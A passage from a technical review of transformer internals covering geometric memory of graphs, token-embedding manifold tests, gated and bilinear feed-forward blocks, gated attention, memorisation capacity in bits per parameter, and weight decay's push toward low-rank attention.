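They also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. They tried times of day, such as late on Wednesday, but 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction that encoded time of day shifted it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. The vector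 stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth transitions may therefore mainly reflect how close layer 28 is to the output. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so their result may not carry over to colours or other continuous quantities. Years are an intermediate case. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a fitted curve to change the release years a model gave for songs, films and books, but how well this worked depended heavily on the target year.

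### Finding a path in a memorised graph

Weekdays and numbers appear often in text, in ways that reveal how they relate. Many facts have no such pattern, so one might expect a network to store them separately, as an associative memory does. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges.

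A path-star graph has a central node, the root, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from it. The last node on each path is a leaf. A tiny version with root R might have the paths R–A–B–C, R–D–E–F and R–G–H–I. The names are arbitrary, so you can't tell from them that nodes G and I are on the same path.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on two kinds of examples. The first kind gives a node as input and a neighbouring node as the answer, and covers every edge in both directions. The second kind gives a leaf as input and the whole path from the root to that leaf as the answer. The researchers held some leaves out of the second kind for testing. In the tiny version, the model might see the complete paths to C and F, but only the separate edges R–G, G–H and H–I. Given the leaf I, it has to produce the path R, G, H, I.

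The hard part is choosing G, because no training example contains both G and I. After that, the model only needs to follow edges it has memorised. On graphs with up to 10,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 steps, the transformers found the paths to held-out leaves with accuracies ranging from well above chance to perfect.

In a harder version, the model never saw whole paths. It learned only the first node after the root for three quarters of the leaves, and the researchers tested it on the remaining quarter. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. A graph that size with ten nodes per path has about 5,000 paths, so a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. But when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, this kind of model fails even on small graphs.

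### Why a table of edges would not be enough

Let $\Phi(u)$ be the learned vector of node $u$. An associative memory gives node $v$ the score

$$\Phi(u)^T\,W\,\Phi(v)$$

where only $W$ encodes the edges, so the score is high only for neighbours. To get from I to G, the model has to look up the node before I, which is H, and then the node before H. A path of ten steps requires a chain of about ten lookups.

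A deep network could carry out such a chain, but it should be very hard to learn. Training only checks whether the final node is right. A chain with one wrong step gives as bad an answer as one with every step wrong, so gradient descent gets no signal from a nearly correct chain. With ten possible operations at each step, there would be ten billion ten-step chains, and only a few would work. This is an intuitive argument rather than a proof about transformers, but an experiment supports it. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the nodes' vectors, forcing the model to store the edges elsewhere, it failed to learn the task.

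With geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the graph, and the score is simply

$$\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

If all the nodes on one path have vectors pointing in roughly the same direction, the model can find G in one step, however long the path is, by choosing the root's neighbour most similar to I. The trained vectors were arranged this way, with leaves more similar to the first node of their own path than to the first nodes of other paths.

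The model answers questions about pairs that never appeared together in training, which is strong evidence against a literal table of edges. The positions of the vectors contain a relation that is not in any of the stored facts.

### Why the cause is unclear

Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out four natural explanations for this arrangement, including training on the path-finding task and a lack of room to store the table. A weaker version of the arrangement also appeared when they trained only on edges, without that task. A model with vectors of about 400 entries has room for roughly $400^2=160{,}000$ associations, and in small graphs the same networks could memorise all the edges with frozen vectors.

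The table isn't harder to find either. On tiny graphs, gradient descent found it in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took a hundred or more. For some graphs, including the path-star graph, the table needs at most about twice as many bits as the geometric solution, and in some versions no more, so the last explanation, that training favours the more compact solution, also seems weak for these graphs.

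They made more progress with Node2Vec, a simpler model that has only one vector per node, scores pairs by their dot product, and has no separate matrix for storing a table. They found that its vectors settle into the smoothest patterns on the graph, those that change least from one node to its neighbour. This tendency is called spectral bias because the patterns are eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

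Two separate chains, A–B–C and D–E–F, show how such patterns can reveal a relation between items that no edge joins. The matrix for these chains has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Its largest eigenvalue, $\sqrt2$, occurs once for each chain, with the pattern $\tfrac12(1,\sqrt2,1)$ on that chain. If we rebuild the matrix from these two patterns alone, the entry for A and B falls from 1 to 0.5, the entry for A and C rises from 0 to 0.35, and the entry for A and D stays at 0. Dropping the weaker patterns has made the ends of each chain similar to each other.

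Earlier theories explained this kind of filtering by vectors too short to hold every pattern, or by added penalties. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, it happened without either, even when the vectors had 100 entries and there were fewer than 100 nodes. As the vectors approach the smooth patterns, the gradient shrinks to zero and training stops changing them. The researchers have proved this only in part, and studying Node2Vec doesn't explain why a transformer, which could use a table, ends up with geometry. They conjecture that transformers have the same bias but mix it with some associative memory, since the transformers' arrangements were less tidy than Node2Vec's.

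The finding is limited as an explanation of why transformer layers work. The same geometry appeared in Mamba and in a small network with neither attention nor skip connections, so the transformer's design isn't responsible for it. The clear arrangement also disappeared when the model used separate input and output vectors for each token, as Llama 3.1 8B does. All the tests used artificial graphs.

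Related work gives some reason to expect similar storage elsewhere. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store random facts by adding the vectors of a subject's attributes and using a small feed-forward block to select the right one. Interventions confirmed this in small trained models, but the evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) studied transformers that had learned an ordering of items. Erasing the direction that encoded the order made direct answers much less accurate but had little effect when the model reasoned step by step. So a model that has stored a relation geometrically may also have another way to reach the answer.

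### Do all the token vectors form one manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that represent tokens before a model's first layer lie on a smooth manifold. They counted the other tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, this count grows as $r^k$, so doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. Plotting the count against $r$ on logarithmic axes therefore gives a line whose slope is the dimension, and a sudden change in slope is evidence against a smooth manifold.

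| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Dimension at small distances (middle half of tokens) | Dimension at larger distances (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 20 to 531 | 8 to 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 8 to 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 9 to 220 | 5 to 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 to 235 | 2 to 145 |

About one token in a thousand fails the test, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one genuine failure is enough to rule it out. Passing the test doesn't show that a token's surroundings are smooth. The wide range of dimensions is further evidence against a single manifold. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure that may have fewer dimensions at larger distances, as a cable looks like a line from far away. Three of the four models failed that test at a few tokens, and Pythia didn't fail it at any. A very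 sharply curved manifold could also fail these tests, so failures don't prove that the space has breaks or corners.

These results concern all the input vectors together. They don't contradict a circle of weekdays or a curve of character counts, which each describe one concept, mostly in later layers. For example, a line and a sheet of paper are each manifolds, but if the line pierces the sheet, the combined shape is not a manifold, because the area around the point where they meet looks like neither a line nor a plane. Similarly, a vocabulary that includes weekdays, numbers, names and fragments of words could easily combine shapes of different dimensions.

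Geometric memory doesn't require a manifold either. The path-star graph isn't a manifold, since thousands of paths meet at its root, and the model only has to give nodes on the same path similar vectors.

Robinson and colleagues' findings count against theories that treat the whole token space as one smooth surface. They also proved that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the input vectors carry through to the output of almost any transformer. They expect prompts containing the irregular tokens to give less stable answers, but left that experiment for later. Havrilla and Liao's scaling theory also assumes a single surface with a fixed dimension. Its dimension estimates come from final-layer vectors, which Robinson and colleagues didn't test. If the dimension varies as much there as at the input, an estimate such as 15 is at best an average over very different regions.

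## Why does multiplying features help?

Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks by comparing a character count with a line width. It compares them by taking the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the text. Multiplying two input-dependent quantities is called a multiplicative interaction. It lets one feature change the effect of another, which a sum of separate effects can't do.

The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1. Suppose a linear function $\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma$ could compute it. The input (0, 0) requires $\gamma=0$, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require $\alpha=\beta=1$. For (1, 1) the function then gives 2, where XOR is 0. A single product corrects this:

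$$\mathrm{XOR}(a,b)=a+b-2ab$$

A layer can also compute XOR without multiplying. If $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, $\phi(a+b)-2\phi(a+b-1)$ equals XOR for all four inputs. For inputs that aren't bits, a plain feed-forward block can approximate a product as closely as we like, because $ab=\tfrac14\big[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big]$ and enough straight segments can approximate the square function. So if products help, they must either save parameters or make training easier.

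### Where a layer multiplies

Attention multiplies features twice, first to compute scores and then to apply the resulting weights to the values. Each score is a weighted sum of products that take one entry from each of two tokens' vectors. These products clearly matter for retrieval, where accuracy collapsed when Dong and colleagues used fixed random attention weights, which removed both kinds of product.

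The third place is the gated feed-forward block of Llama and similar models. The 2017 transformer worked well without this gate, so the gate needs a separate explanation.

### Few parameters, or easy learning?

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, treated gates, attention and several other designs as versions of one operation. To combine two vectors $x$ and $z$, a standard layer multiplies each by a matrix and adds the results. Their layer adds a product term:

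$$f(x,z)=z^T\mathbf{W}x+z^TU+Vx+b$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ is a three-dimensional array with a separate matrix for each output number. A gate is the special case that multiplies each entry of $x$ by its own factor, computed from $z$.

They proved that networks built from such layers can represent every function that ordinary networks of the same kind can, and can exactly represent some that ordinary networks can't. They admit that this means little by itself, since adding a strange enough activation function would also enlarge the set of functions. As stronger evidence, they measured how many parameters a network with one hidden layer needs to learn a simple function to within a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and dot products, the number seemed to grow exponentially with vector length when the network was plain, but only quadratically when it was multiplicative. Plain networks were better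 at adding two vectors.

Plain networks can represent a dot product compactly, so a limit on what they can represent can't explain the exponential growth. A dot product of two vectors of length $d$ is a sum of $d$ products, and each product is a difference of two squares. If a network approximates each square with $k$ straight segments, the squared error falls as $1/k^4$, so $k$ only has to grow as $d^{1/4}$ to keep the total error fixed. That takes about $d^{5/4}$ hidden units and $d^{9/4}$ parameters, which is only slightly faster than quadratic growth. Gradient descent apparently didn't find this solution. In this test, building the product into the layer mainly made the function easier to learn.

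### Gated linear units

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units (GLUs) in 2016. With $\sigma$ mapping any number into the range from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant terms, a GLU computes

$$\mathrm{GLU}(z)=\sigma(W_Gz)\odot W_Uz$$

Four years later, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions in place of $\sigma$. Using $t\,\sigma(t)$, a smooth relative of zeroing called Swish or SiLU, gives SwiGLU:

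$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(z)=\big(W_Gz\odot\sigma(W_Gz)\big)\odot W_Uz$$

A gated block has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 units to keep parameters and computation the same as in an ungated block. He trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text.

| Feed-forward block | Function applied to the first factor | Log perplexity (lower is better) |
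|---|---|---|
| Plain, zeroing negatives | no second factor | 1.677 |
| Plain, with Swish | no second factor | 1.683 |
| GLU | $\sigma(t)$ | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | none | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | zeroing negatives | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | $t\,\sigma(t)$ | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | another smooth relative of zeroing | 1.633 |

SwiGLU lowered perplexity by about 4% compared with the plain block. Swish without a gate didn't help, so the improvement came from multiplying by the second factor. The bilinear block, which multiplies two linear functions and has no other non-linearity, achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement. Shazeer offered no explanation for these results.

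*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reproduced the result in models with 223 million parameters, measuring a final loss of 1.865 for the plain design and 1.806 for SwiGLU. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen then adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

### Blocks that only multiply

Bilinear blocks are useful for studying products because nothing else in them is non-linear. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, rewrote each hidden unit as $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^Twv^Tx$. Any chosen direction of the block's output is then $x^TQx$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$, whose eigenvectors $e_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give

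$$x^TQx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

XOR needs only one term of this kind. A bit equals its own square, so the XOR of bits $a$ and $b$ is $a+b-2ab=(a-b)^2$, which one hidden unit can compute by multiplying $a-b$ by itself.

In a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". Features for negation and negative sentiment drive one of its outputs, which makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely. Neither kind of feature has much effect alone, but their product is large when both are present, so the circuit works roughly like a logical "and". An approximation using the two most important eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output's actual strength. Pearce and colleagues picked this circuit because it was clear, so it may not be typical.

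They also measured how much worse a model does when multiplication is the only non-linearity in the block. Trained on the same amount of text, small models reached losses of 1.337 with bilinear blocks and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the gap nearly disappeared (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear blocks ran faster. Converting a finished model was harder. The researchers gradually removed the non-linearity from the gates of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model, although the gap was still shrinking. That difference is not negligible, since the whole advantage of SwiGLU over a plain block in Shazeer's test was 0.041.

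### Parabolas instead of straight lines

*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) explains the gate's benefit by the shape of the functions a block can produce. With one input number, a plain block that zeroes negatives produces a graph made of straight segments. With a gate, each active unit contributes the product of two linear functions, which is a parabola. If $n$ units divide the input range into pieces of width $1/n$, straight segments can follow a smooth curve with an error proportional to $1/n^2$, while parabolas can achieve $1/n^3$. Doubling the number of units therefore cuts the error to a quarter without gates and to an eighth with them. Trained networks came close to these rates, with measured exponents of −2.13 without gates and −3.08 with them.

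The advantage depends on the function being smooth, and it was less consistent with more inputs. On an artificial problem with five inputs, doubling the network's size cut the error by about 32% without gates and 50% with them. On California house prices, with eight inputs, doubling cut the error by only 6% with or without gates. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models. Token vectors have thousands of entries, so an advantage that disappeared with eight inputs is weak evidence about language models, unless the relevant functions depend on only a few directions.

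### Less interference between examples

The other explanation concerns training. When gradient descent adjusts parameters to improve one prediction, it also changes the predictions for other examples. The neural tangent kernel measures this with the dot product of two gradients,

$$K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, showed that in a wide, untrained two-layer network, adding a gate multiplies each $K_{ij}$ by roughly $x_i\cdot x_j/d$. The cosine similarity of two gradients is then multiplied by the cosine similarity of the inputs. If the gradients had a similarity of 0.8 and the inputs 0.5, the similarity of the gradients falls to 0.4, so correcting one prediction disturbs the other less.

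With $n$ random examples in $d$ dimensions, gating lowers the kernel's condition number from order $n/d$ to order $n/d^2$. The number of training steps needed to reach a given error is, at worst, proportional to the condition number, so the gated network should train faster. The theory predicts that the plain network leads at first and the gated one overtakes it, and small networks behaved this way. Gated blocks also lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and an image model.

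Lyu and colleagues compared models with and without gates at the same training loss and found nearly the same gap between training loss and loss on new data. This suggests that gates speed up training but don't make a model generalise better. Shazeer's results are compatible with that, since SwiGLU's lead in loss over the plain block shrank from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 after eight times as many. However, leads often shrink as losses fall, whatever caused them.

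Evidence also suggests that a few products explain little of what trained blocks compute. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) took 36 blocks from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, fitted the best linear approximation to each, and then added a bilinear part of rank 16. This addition typically raised explained variance by less than one percentage point. But a gated block in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies 14,336 pairs of numbers, so the result only rules out the possibility that a small set of products accounts for most of what a block computes.

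### Putting a gate on attention

A head's value and output matrices act as a single low-rank linear map, because there is no non-linearity between them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put a gate between them. They work mainly at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Their preferred version multiplies a head's output $o_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's normalised vector $z_i$:

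$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(W_\theta z_i)$$

They compared over 30 variants in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters (2.5 billion active per token) and dense models with 1.7 billion. The mixture-of-experts models below each trained on 400 billion tokens. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics problems.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
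| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 | 52.5 |
| Gate on head outputs, one factor per entry | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| Gate on head outputs, one factor per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2 | 50.5 |
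| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.4 | 50.9 |

Gating clearly lowered perplexity most when applied to head outputs or values, the two positions between the value and output matrices. Using one gating factor per head worked nearly as well as using one per entry, and added less than a hundredth as many parameters. Adding heads or experts helped much less, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the improvement.

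The benefit was smaller in dense models of equal total size. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.180 without the gate and 6.130 with it. But gated models tolerated higher learning rates. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, and only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer run with larger batches, the ungated model failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated one did slightly better than at the lower rate.

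### Non-linearity or sparsity?

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The gate adds a non-linearity between two linear maps, and it is sparse, meaning that most of its factors are close to zero, in a pattern that depends on the input. They tested these reasons by changing each head's output in other ways:

| Change to each head's output | Perplexity | Share of the full improvement |
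|---|---|---|
| Apply SiLU, with no added parameters | 5.975 | 19% |
| Multiply by learned factors that are the same for every input | 5.917 | 41% |
| Multiply by a gate that stays between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 48% |
| Add a linear function of the token's vector | 5.882 | 54% |
| Normalise each head separately | 5.847 | 68% |
| Multiply by a gate that uses SiLU | 5.822 | 77% |
| Add a function of the token's vector that uses SiLU | 5.821 | 77% |
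| Multiply by the standard gate, which uses $\sigma$ | 5.761 | 100% |

Non-linearity can't be the whole explanation, because two of these changes add none. Adding a linear function of the token's vector gave more than half the improvement. Multiplying by learned factors that are the same for every input gave two fifths. This multiplication is linear, although Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to non-linearity. The output matrix could absorb the factors, so they don't let the model represent anything new. Unless the gain is just variation between runs, it must come from how the model trains. The factors may help because they start at 0.5, which halves attention's contribution relative to the skip connection. Giorlandino and Goldt's theory predicts that strong skip connections help deep transformers to train.

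The table also weakens the case for multiplication. Qiu and colleagues conclude that multiplying works better than adding, but their best multiplicative gate uses $\sigma$ while their additive version uses SiLU. With SiLU in both, perplexity is nearly the same. The multiplicative version is better on MMLU and GSM8K, and the additive one is better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. The remaining advantage may come from $\sigma$, which can close a gate but can't reverse or amplify a signal.

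The evidence on sparsity is better, though also incomplete. In the best model the factors averaged 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed. Keeping them between 0.5 and 1 removed about half the improvement, but it also changed the size of attention's output. Gates on values were less effective, perhaps because each gate depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can't close for one later token and stay open for another.

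Sparse gates also reduced the share of attention that heads gave to the first token, from an average of 46.7% without gates to 4.8% with the best gate. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that an output gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to a token that carries no information. But this isn't the main reason for the lower perplexity. A gate shared by all heads still left 30% of attention on the first token, yet its perplexity was 5.801, close to the 5.792 of separate gates with one factor per head. The change may matter more for long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended two models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of using long contexts, and the ungated one scored 31.7. Before the extension, at 32,000 tokens, their scores were nearly equal.

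In a small experiment in *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested the non-linearity without adding parameters, by applying SiLU to the values before attention averages them. In a model with 26 million parameters, perplexity fell from 20.2 to 19.7, and all three pairs of runs improved. In a smaller model at its best learning rate, the reduction was 3.1%. SiLU also changes the average and spread of the values, so Yu and Zhou tested this effect separately from that of the function's shape. Shifting and rescaling the values without SiLU reduced perplexity by 1.1%. Applying SiLU and then restoring the original average and spread reduced it by only 0.4%. Most of the benefit therefore required both the function's shape and the change in average and spread.

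### Does a gate select an entry?

When a gate's factors are all 0 or 1, it can resemble the part of a lookup table that selects which entries contribute. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) similarly treats gated attention as a mixture of experts. It proves that recovering attention's parameters takes a polynomial number of examples with gating, rather than an exponential number without it. Recovering the parameters is a stricter goal than predicting well, since many different parameters can give the same predictions.

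The selection reading suits the gates on attention, which are mostly closed and can't go below zero. It also suits the gate in Engram, which suppresses a retrieved row that doesn't fit the context. It fits feed-forward blocks less well, because even a plain hidden unit has a switch. Zeroing negatives multiplies $k\cdot x$ by 1 or 0. The second factor in a gated block adds a separate measurement of the input, which determines whether to add or subtract the value, and how much.

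Suppose a hidden unit's gate opens after "not", and the sign of its second factor depends on sentiment. That unit can then make "good" more likely when the sentiment is negative and less likely when it is positive. A literal lookup table would need a separate entry for each case. In a bilinear block, swapping the matrices that produce the two factors leaves the output unchanged, so we can't say which factor is the gate.

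The difference grows when a rule combines many features. A table that gives the parity of 20 bits (whether the number of ones is odd) needs $2^{20}$, or about a million, rows. Nineteen XORs, each using one product, can compute the same parity, and a network can arrange them in five rounds. This doesn't show that training finds such a rule from examples, but experiments with cellular automata can test that.

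## Do transformers work because they have more parameters than they need?

A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Such a model can fit the noise in the data as easily as the pattern, so a perfect training score is weak evidence that it will do well on new cases. For example, a network with enough parameters could store the parity of every string in its training data without learning any rule. Classical statistics predicted that large models would fail in roughly this way, so textbooks advised keeping the number of parameters well below the number of examples.

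Researchers ignored this advice when building neural networks, and the networks did well. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit random labels, although the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. Reizinger and colleagues cite this work to explain why classical guarantees fail for deep learning. Those guarantees depend on how many functions a type of model can represent, which is the same whether the labels are random or true.

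### The second fall in error

In linear regression, adding features beyond the number of examples can reduce the error caused by noise, which the textbook advice missed. Suppose we fit 100 examples, with noise of variance 1, using $p$ random Gaussian features of equal variance. If several sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, we choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. On new cases, the noise adds an average squared error of $p/(99-p)$ when $p$ is below 99 and $100/(p-101)$ when $p$ is above 101.

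| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it often includes huge values that cancel out on the training examples but not on other data. With 1,000 features, many sets fit exactly, and the smallest has modest coefficients. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found it in deep networks, including transformers.

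The table doesn't show how much of the pattern the smallest fit misses. With 1,000 equally strong features, it captures on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true coefficients. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a linear model can fit noise exactly and still predict well, which they called benign overfitting. Roughly, the pattern has to lie along a few strong directions in the data, and there must be many other, weak directions. The model can then store each example's noise in weak directions that new examples barely share. Extra parameters therefore help only when the data are suitable and the training method tends to find small solutions.

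### How much can a parameter store?

These results describe models that fit their training data exactly. Whether a language model can do that depends on how much text its parameters can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random text, which offers nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried $64\times11=704$ bits. As with Lempel-Ziv, a probability of $p$ corresponds to $-\log_2p$ bits, so the number of bits the model has memorised is

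$$704-(-\log_2p)$$

They added this up over all the training sequences and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. Small GPT-style transformers held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

Other experiments have produced estimates from 0.5 to 3.95 bits. Tan, Du and Feng repeated the test by retraining all the parameters of a small model and found 3.95 bits (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues used random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). Song and Ye used random answers to arithmetic questions and found about 0.8 bits (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026). Nguyen, Norman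 and Reddy used random strings of 100 bits and found 0.5 to 1 bits (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026).

Training time probably explains part of the spread. Tan and colleagues' model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on common strings far more often than rare ones, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times each in the 12-layer models' training. They also counted only strings that a model predicted with at least 90% accuracy, which leaves out partly memorized strings.

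Basareh and colleagues dispute the usual view that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size. In their experiments, this capacity grew exponentially with the length of the model's vectors. But the comparison leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew with the dataset because every entity had its own token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the model had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store all the facts, each of those parameters would have needed to hold about 150 bits, but an ordinary computer number has 32. Most of the information must therefore have been in the token vectors, which held 99% of the parameters. When these are counted too, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, which is compatible with proportional growth.

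### More text than fits

The table compares capacity with the amount of training text. The figures for Llama come from Morris and colleagues, those for Qwen from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), and those for the two V4 models, whose weights are public, from DeepSeek (2026). The last column assumes 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Capacity per training token (bits) |
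|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 15 | 1,900 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 | 32.8 | 36 | 1,100 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 110 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 21 | 0.17 |

At one bit per character and four characters per token, English text carries about four bits per token. To memorise its training text, Llama would need about 17 trillion parameters, some 2,000 times as many as it has. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 23 times its own parameter count. These figures are rough, because training text contains repetition and the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from small models without mixture-of-experts layers. But the gaps are wide enough that none of these models is likely to be overparameterised in the classical sense.

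Transformers can still memorise a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 50,000 novels if it stored nothing else, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which commercial models reproduced much of the first Harry Potter book word for word. Popular passages recur many times in training text, which makes them easier to memorise.

Most theory of overparameterised networks concerns the interpolation regime, in which a model fits its training data exactly and the question is whether it also does well on new data. Reizinger and colleagues instead place language models in a "saturation regime", where the loss is already close to its minimum on both training text and new text. Their experiments, in which models with equal loss behave differently, belong to this regime.

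A finished model does have surplus capacity again when it is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Tan and colleagues froze a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and trained an add-on with 550,000. The add-on alone memorised 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, so the whole model could easily memorise a typical fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

### Redundant factors in attention

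A model can be far too small to memorise its text and still describe its own layers with more numbers than necessary. One example is Shalizi's point that rotating the query and key matrices together changes no score, since the rotation $O$ cancels out:

$$(OW_Qu)\cdot(OW_Kv)=u^TW_Q^TO^TOW_Kv=(W_Qu)\cdot(W_Kv)$$

Similarly, replacing the value matrix $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_OW_V$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$.

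This redundancy accounts for few parameters. If a head uses vectors of 128 entries and token vectors have 4,096, $M$ has 16,384 entries, or 1.6% of the 1.05 million in the two matrices. In Llama, rotary encoding acts between the query and key matrices, which removes most of the freedom to choose $M$ for that pair.

Writing a matrix as a product can matter more than these counts suggest, because of weight decay. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls every parameter towards zero, much like a penalty on the squares of the parameters. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied its effect on such products in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*.

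For example, suppose two numbers $a$ and $b$ must multiply to a positive number $s$. Since $a^2+b^2-2ab=(a-b)^2\ge0$, the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is at least $s$, and it equals $s$ when $a=b=\sqrt s$. Penalising the squares of the factors therefore amounts to penalising the product rather than its square.

For matrices, let $\|A\|^2$ be the sum of the squared entries of $A$, and write the product as rotation, stretch and rotation, $AB^T=USV^T$. The stretch $S=U^TAB^TV$ has the singular values $\sigma_r$ on its diagonal, and its trace (the sum of the diagonal) gives

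$$\sum_r\sigma_r=\mathrm{tr}\big(U^TA\,B^TV\big)\le\|A\|\,\|B\|\le\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second is the one for ordinary numbers. Both become equalities when each factor takes the square root of every singular value, $A=U\sqrt S$ and $B=V\sqrt S$. The smallest penalty for factoring a given product is therefore exactly the sum of its singular values.

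This favours low rank. Singular values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, whereas $\sqrt2$ and 0 have the same sum of squares but give a penalty of only 1.41. In a simple linear model with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value and sets any smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda=1$, target values of 3 and 0.5 become 2 and 0. If the model used one matrix instead of two factors, the same penalty would halve both values, to 1.5 and 0.25, and the rank would stay at 2.

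Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that under idealised gradient descent, the penalty on the factors approaches the sum of singular values exponentially fast. The pressure towards low rank should therefore begin long before training ends, which matters because training usually stops well before a language model converges.

### Does the pressure towards low rank help?

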